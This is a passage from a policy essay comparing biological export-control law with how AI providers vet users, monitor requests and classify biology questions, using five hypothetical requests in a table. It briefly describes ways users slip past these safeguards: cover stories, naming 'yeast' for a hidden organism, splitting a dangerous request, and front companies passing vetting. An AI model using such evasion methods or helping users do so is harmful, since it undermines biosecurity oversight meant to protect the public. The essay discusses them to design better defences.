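These cases show that monitoring can find some suspicious users, but they don't show what share it finds, because a company cannot count the people whose cover stories worked. Some of the users it finds will also have received useful answers before anyone noticed a pattern.

Export law's idea of a red flag would help with uncertain cases. A model can try to resolve a red flag by asking what the work is for. It should treat an obvious joke differently from a believable threat. If the red flag is serious, the provider could suspend the account and have a person review it.

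Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. This partly resembles the Australia Group's "no undercut" policy, although a company may share intelligence about a user long after that user has tried another model.

### Country groups, named organisations and vetted access

Export law relaxes some controls for allied countries and tightens them for others. An AI company can easily do the same by checking where an account is based, and some already check this for other purposes. The rules for Anthropic's AI for Science programme, which gives researchers free use of its models, exclude residents of countries including China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The rule depends on residence, not citizenship, so an Iranian scientist living in Paris can apply.

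Checking a user's location reveals almost nothing about whether they are dangerous, and users can disguise where they are. Approving named organisations is more useful, because the provider can examine the laboratory and hold it responsible for its staff. Commerce took this approach when it first relaxed the June 2026 order.

OpenAI's trusted-access terms resemble a licence for a stated purpose. The customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have:

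- channels for reporting misconduct;
- controls on insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access; and
- a named person who oversees use of the programme.

The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. These terms resemble a technology control plan, but they cover all misuse, not just access by foreigners.

Organisations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, which is designed for life sciences research. According to Axios, OpenAI planned to reserve it for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security and governance. In a September update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI announced that eligible organisations worldwide could use it. OpenAI also offers advanced models to developers and governments working on defences against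 biological threats, arguing in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that defenders need tools as powerful as the threats they face. The EAR's exception for foreign government agencies engaged in biodefence has a similar purpose.

Anthropic gives vetted customers different safeguards on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable 5.2 is available to the public and Mythos 5.2 only to approved organisations. Biologists apply through the company's Life Sciences Verification Program, which also loosens the biology safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. Customers using Mythos models must normally let Anthropic keep data for 30 days for safety monitoring, much as exporters have to keep records.

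The programme is recent. In late August, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists were still limited to Opus models, and the company was working with the US government on wider access. Before then, applicants for Anthropic's *Rare disease research grants* whose work might trigger the classifiers could be eligible for exemptions, which resemble a licence for a single project.

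Vetting organisations has two main drawbacks. It favours established institutions over small companies and independent scientists, who may have no compliance officer to name. Developing countries make a similar complaint about the Australia Group, and it would be stronger against a company that can reject applicants without giving reasons. Approval also does not rule out a dangerous insider. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks, for example, would have passed most checks on identity and affiliation. Providers therefore still need to monitor approved users.

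Vetting individuals would help people without an institutional affiliation, but it would reduce their privacy. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that checks on consumers could involve a government document, a photo or video, and measurements of the user's face. Proof of identity helps a provider recognise a banned user who returns, but it does not reveal what a new user intends.

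### The five requests in one table

Suppose a provider sorts requests by task and ignores which organism is involved, where the information came from, who is asking and why. It blocks help with altering a microorganism, producing one in quantity or fixing production problems, and answers everything else.

| | A: published papers on a listed virus | B: unpublished process for a listed bacterium | C: failing fermentation, no organism named | D: lawfully bought controlled fermenter | E: routine question, stated weapons aim |
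|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed item and covered activity | Listed virus, but not its development or production | Yes, production | Unknown | Listed machine, but only part of "use" in US law | No |
| Peculiar to the listed item | Doesn't matter | Parts of the process | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| Published or research exemption | Yes, published | No | Yes, for common faults | Yes, for public manuals | Yes, published |
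| Minimum-information rule | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Applies if a government approved the machine's export | Doesn't apply |
| Recipient's country | Doesn't matter | Matters | Matters only if the advice is controlled | Matters only if the advice is controlled | Doesn't matter to the ban on supporting weapons |
| Known weapons purpose | No | No | No | No | Yes, if believable |
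| **Legal outcome** | No licence | Licence for some foreign recipients | Probably no licence | No further licence | US persons may not help without a licence |
| **Task-only outcome** | Answer | Block | Block | Answer | Answer |
| **Reason for any difference** | None | The law considers the recipient | The law considers the organism and spares general advice | None | The law considers the purpose |

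The table's entry for E is based on a foreign user. If the user and the provider are both in the United States, the criminal ban on biological weapons applies instead.

Request C is a problem for any rule based on task alone. The rule in the table blocks troubleshooting, so it blocks every brewer who asks about a spoiled batch. If the provider allowed troubleshooting, the brewer would get help, but so would a person growing a listed bacterium who left out its name. Moving the boundary between tasks cannot fix this, because both people need help with the same task.

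The simplest remedy is to have the model ask what is in the vessel, which an honest user can answer in one sentence. A liar can answer "yeast", and the advice about yeast may still help if it concerns contamination or poor mixing. The provider has to accept some of this risk or refuse many harmless users. It can reduce the risk by checking whether the details of the problem fit the user's story, which a model that is good at biology can do better than a sales clerk.

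Request E fails for a different reason. The task is harmless when almost anyone does it, so no sensible list of dangerous tasks would include it. A provider that wants to refuse E must also consider the user's purpose. Refusing may only teach the user not to state that purpose next time, but it gives the provider a reason to review the account's other requests.

For B, the task-only rule is stricter than the law. It would refuse the company's own scientist, who already has the process document and wants help understanding it. Vetted access deals with this case by letting the provider approve the company and its work in advance.

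### How an AI provider differs from an exporter

An AI company does not need a licensing law to refuse a request. Governments need precise definitions because breaking export law can lead to prison, whereas a user refused by one model can usually ask another. A provider can therefore use vaguer rules and change them quickly. This helps when a new model is more dangerous than expected, but it leaves users with less protection. For example, OpenAI may suspend a customer's trusted access at its sole discretion. If every leading company refused to help with the same field of research, the effect on a biologist would be close to a legal ban, but the biologist could not challenge it in court.

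Export law is also aimed mainly at foreign governments, so its nationality test would miss a domestic attacker. Foreign programmes still matter to a provider. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state can set up a respectable front company with skilled staff, so it may pass vetting more easily than a lone attacker. Providers need to check an organisation's ownership and activities as well as its name.

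A more practical difference is that a model has to decide in seconds, while licensing officers have weeks. Vetted access solves part of this problem by checking users' identity and purpose, the slow part, before they start. The model still has to classify each question immediately, and it will make mistakes. Falling back to a weaker model limits the harm from those mistakes, because a student whose question the classifier wrongly flags still gets an answer from the weaker model.

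Officials can also read a document before they decide whether an exporter may send it, but a conversation changes as the user asks follow-up questions. A conversation that begins with Request D could move from repairing a fermenter to growing a pathogen in it. Controls on technical assistance fit this situation better than controls on documents. A provider could approve a laboratory's whole project, as the State Department does for defence services, and check whether the laboratory's questions stay within the agreed limits.

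For ordinary users, the classifier has to check the conversation again as it develops. Anthropic's checks cover everything a Fable model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. This makes it harder to hide a dangerous request by splitting it up, but it can also cause puzzling refusals. A paper in a user's folder may trigger a block even if the user asked about something else. Switching back to Fable after a block may also trigger the classifier again, because the original request is still in the conversation.

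### The case against using export law as a model

A critic could argue that AI companies should ignore export law and measure the danger directly. They can give novices and trained biologists a model, see which tasks it helps them complete, and restrict help with the tasks that matter most for making a weapon. Marshall and colleagues did not need export classifications to write *BioTIER*. Some distinctions in export law depend on the word "and", or on whether a bird flu virus makes chickens ill. Nobody has shown that export controls on biological knowledge have prevented an attack. Borrowing from export law might also encourage officials to treat every AI answer as an export, which would bring the delays and legal risks that safety testers already face.

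Most of this is right. Direct tests are better evidence of which tasks are dangerous than a control list is, and a provider has no reason to adopt the 20-litre threshold or the American definition of "use". The cost of legal compliance is also a good reason for a company to write its own rules in plain language instead of using ECCNs.

A company might learn from a test that its model greatly improves people's ability to troubleshoot cell culture, but it would still have to decide what to tell a vaccine maker, a student with a published protocol, a technician repairing a machine and a person who has mentioned a weapon. Export officials have had to deal with each of these cases, and companies can learn as much from their mistakes as from their successes. Fouchier's dispute, for instance, suggests that "basic research" may not mean the same thing to a virologist and to the person reviewing the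 application.

An AI company can't work out from export controls how much help is too much. Licensing officers refuse exports that would make a "material contribution" to a biological weapon, but they normally judge a particular item going to a known buyer. The company has to set its threshold for millions of strangers, so it needs evidence about what its own model enables them to do.
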